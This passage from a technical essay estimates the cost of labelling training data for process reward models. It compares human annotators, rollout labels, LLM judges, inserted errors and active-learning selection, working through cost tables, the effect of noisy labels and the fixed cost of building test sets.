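*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates that suggest a value for $A$. QwQ-32B judged 563,030 solutions, using an estimated 20% as many tokens as the 4.3 billion behind UniversalPRM, an earlier evaluator trained on judge labels, and 6% as many as the 17 billion behind Qwen's filtered labels. These percentages imply about 1,500 to 1,800 generated tokens per solution. The judge therefore writes about a tenth as many tokens as the rollouts in the example, but it is a larger model, so the saving in money is smaller.

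Inserting an error takes one rewrite, perhaps 100 tokens, and a check that the result is wrong, which can take far more. SPC, the self-play critic, checked rewrites by sampling continuations from both the original and the rewritten step. With eight continuations from each version, one check halfway through the ten-step solution takes 4,000 tokens. Only 21.5% of the untrained generator's rewrites passed, rising to 33.6% after training, so each accepted error would take 12,000 to 19,000 tokens, more than finding a natural error by binary search.

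The table converts these figures into the cost of labeling 1,000 ten-step solutions. It leaves out the cost of reading and writing the original solutions.

| Label source | Work per solution | Cost per 1,000 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Person, 20 seconds to 1 minute per step | 3 to 10 minutes | $1,400–12,500 |
| Rollouts from every step, 7-billion-parameter completer | 18,000 tokens | $3.60 |
| Rollouts with binary search | 6,700 tokens | $1.30 |
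| Judge with 32 billion parameters, one check | 1,500–1,800 tokens | $1.50–1.80 |
| Same judge, 16 votes | 24,000–29,000 tokens | $24–29 |
| Inserted error with a rollout check | 12,000–19,000 tokens | $2.40–3.80 |

Inserted errors are cheaper when no model has to check them. Using a rule to change the result of a correct sum costs almost nothing, and errors inserted in code can be checked by running the tests. Pisano and Navigli's planning puzzles need no GPU, because a planner labels the moves on ordinary processors and many puzzles can run at once. The researchers left out puzzles with very long solutions, mainly because they expected PRMs to learn little from them, and this also kept the planner fast.

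### Choosing what to label

Another way to save money is to label only the solutions the evaluator is likely to learn from. Duan and colleagues built ActPRM, a PRM with several output heads that each score every step. A step counts as uncertain if the heads' average score is between 0.05 and 0.95 or if their scores vary by more than a small threshold. The judge labels a solution only if a step at or before the first predicted error is uncertain.

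In a test on 100,000 solutions, ActPRM reached a ProcessBench F1 of 67.3 with half the labels, matching the score from training on all of them. A PRM trained on the same number of randomly chosen solutions scored 3.3 points lower. Applied to 1.06 million more solutions, the method skipped 47% of them and raised F1 to 75.0, compared with 73.5 for Qwen's released PRM.

Selection explains only part of why ActPRM reportedly needed just 6% of Qwen's labelling budget. It roughly halved the number of labels, and the rest of the saving came from using one judge and no rollouts. ActPRM's judge, QwQ-32B, was also much better, scoring 81.6 on ProcessBench compared with 61.2 for the judge behind Qwen's labels. The token counts for other teams' datasets are estimates, since Qwen's training data isn't public.

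A developer can also select data after labelling it, but that saves only training time. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied a dataset of 565,000 solutions to problems with pictures. Only 3.6% of its 3.17 million step labels mark an error, and fewer than 8% of the solutions contain both correct and wrong steps. The team ranked each solution by

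$$\big(p(1-p) + 0.05\big)\,R$$

where $p$ is the share of steps labelled correct and $R$ is the average success rate of continuations from those steps. A solution with six of ten steps labelled correct and a success rate of 0.5 scores 0.145. One with no errors and a success rate of 0.9 scores only 0.045, because it has no wrong steps to learn from.

For one base model, training on the top 10% of solutions matched training on the full dataset in finding errors (65.5 against 65.1 on VisualProcessBench, which calculates F1 differently from ProcessBench). One run reached that level with 95.5% less training compute. A second base model needed the top 25% of solutions to match the full dataset.

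But computing $R$ requires the rollouts, so the team still needed all 51 million continuations. To save on labelling, a developer would have to choose solutions before knowing their labels. Choosing 10% at random gave scores 2.3 and 3.6 points below those from the full dataset for the two base models. That is a modest loss for a 90% cut in labelling cost, though at 5% the second model's score fell by 12 points.

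### The cost of a useful label

If each label costs $c$ and the developer discards a share $d$ of the labels, each remaining label costs $c/(1-d)$. Consensus filtering kept about 40% of the samples in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, so each kept sample cost about 2.5 times as much as running the rollouts and the judge on one solution. DeepMind's team dropped 21% of its human labels, which raised the cost of each remaining label by about a quarter.

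Wrong labels that stay in the training set also raise the cost. If a share $\eta$ of labels is wrong at random, each wrong label cancels a correct one, and $n$ labels carry a net signal of $n(1-2\eta)$. The random variation stays about the same, so matching the evidence from $n$ clean labels takes roughly

$$\frac{n}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

noisy ones. The next table applies this to the earlier comparisons with human labels.

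| Labels | Share that disagreed with people | Noisy labels needed per clean label |
|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* rollouts on GSM8K | 14% | 1.9 |
| Rollouts on PRM800K's test set | 33.5–39% | 9–21 |
| Qwen3-32B, one check | 24% | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, 16 checks with a vote on each step | 11% | 1.6 |

By this measure, rollout labels on hard problems cost more than labels from a single judge check, even with binary search, but 21 rollout labels still cost far less than one human label. Voting also looks like poor value by this formula, because 16 checks cost 16 times as much as one and reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of only about 2.3. It would be better to check 16 different solutions once each.

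However, real labelling mistakes are not random, and adding more labels doesn't cancel consistent mistakes. A cheap label can therefore be expensive per point of accuracy. When Zhang's team went from 860,000 to 3 million unfiltered rollout samples, F1 rose by only 0.1 points. At 18,000 tokens each, the extra samples would cost about $7,700. Filtering with a 72-billion-parameter judge model raised F1 by 26 points. Having the judge read all 3 million samples would cost about $9,600, assuming 1,600 tokens per sample and $2 per million tokens.

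The most useful comparison is the cost of reaching the same accuracy. The PRMs in this table all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

| Training labels | Estimated labelling cost | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, human | $150,000–1.4 million | 56.5 |
| SCAN's smaller dataset, rollouts on 101,000 solutions | $350 | 56.8 |
| ActPRM's first test, about 50,000 solutions labelled by QwQ-32B | $75–90 | 67.3 |

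Even if these estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, automatic labels are much cheaper than human ones for the same average F1. But SCAN's PRMs reject far more correct solutions to Olympiad problems than the PRM trained on PRM800K, so the two kinds of label aren't interchangeable. The estimates also leave out the work behind the automatic labels. SCAN needs problems with known answers, which people usually had to write or check. ActPRM needs a judge whose training cost far more than PRM800K, and no such judge was available when OpenAI collected its labels.

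The number of human labels that one automatic label can replace also depends on the test. Sun and colleagues trained small Qwen models on EpicPRM's 50,000 automatic labels and on the human labels in PRM800K, then used them to choose among 128 solutions to each MATH problem. When Gemma2-9B wrote the solutions, it took more than 500,000 human labels to beat EpicPRM's 50,000, so one EpicPRM label replaced about ten human labels. On ProcessBench, which tests finding errors, the model trained on all of PRM800K scored 41.1 and the EpicPRM model scored 35.5. The experiment gives no such ratio for finding errors, because the EpicPRM model never matched the PRM800K model's score.

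### Fixed costs

Some costs don't depend on the number of labels, such as writing the guidelines, settling disputed cases, and recruiting and training annotators. DeepMind's team screened 91 candidates to find 21 annotators for fewer than 10,000 step labels. Automatic methods need some of this work too. Sun and colleagues used 1,000 human-labelled steps from PRM800K to choose the cut-off for their rollout labels, although they suspected that almost any cut-off would have improved on the usual rule.

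The largest fixed cost is often the test set. ProcessBench took about five expert readings for each solution kept, or 17,000 in total, including those by extra readers and those of discarded solutions. At 10 to 30 minutes per reading, the labels cost between $70,000 and $640,000. Other teams can now use them for free, which is one reason research on evaluators still focuses so heavily on competition mathematics.

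A team working in a new field would have to pay for its own test set. One that took as much work as Hard2Verify would cost $12,500 to $37,500, while SCAN's entire training set cost about $750. Even cheaper training labels would hardly change the total, so any extra money would be better spent on the test set or a better judge.

Whether training an evaluator saves money depends on how many solutions it will check. Ding and colleagues measured their PRMs at 44 solutions per second on four GPUs, compared with 0.5 for a prompted reasoning model of similar size that scored slightly lower on ProcessBench. At $2 per GPU hour, the trained PRM saves about 0.44 cents per solution. Not counting the cost of training, those savings would cover the $350 for SCAN's smaller dataset after about 80,000 solutions. They would cover PRM800K's human labels, at the low estimate of $150,000, after about 34 million.
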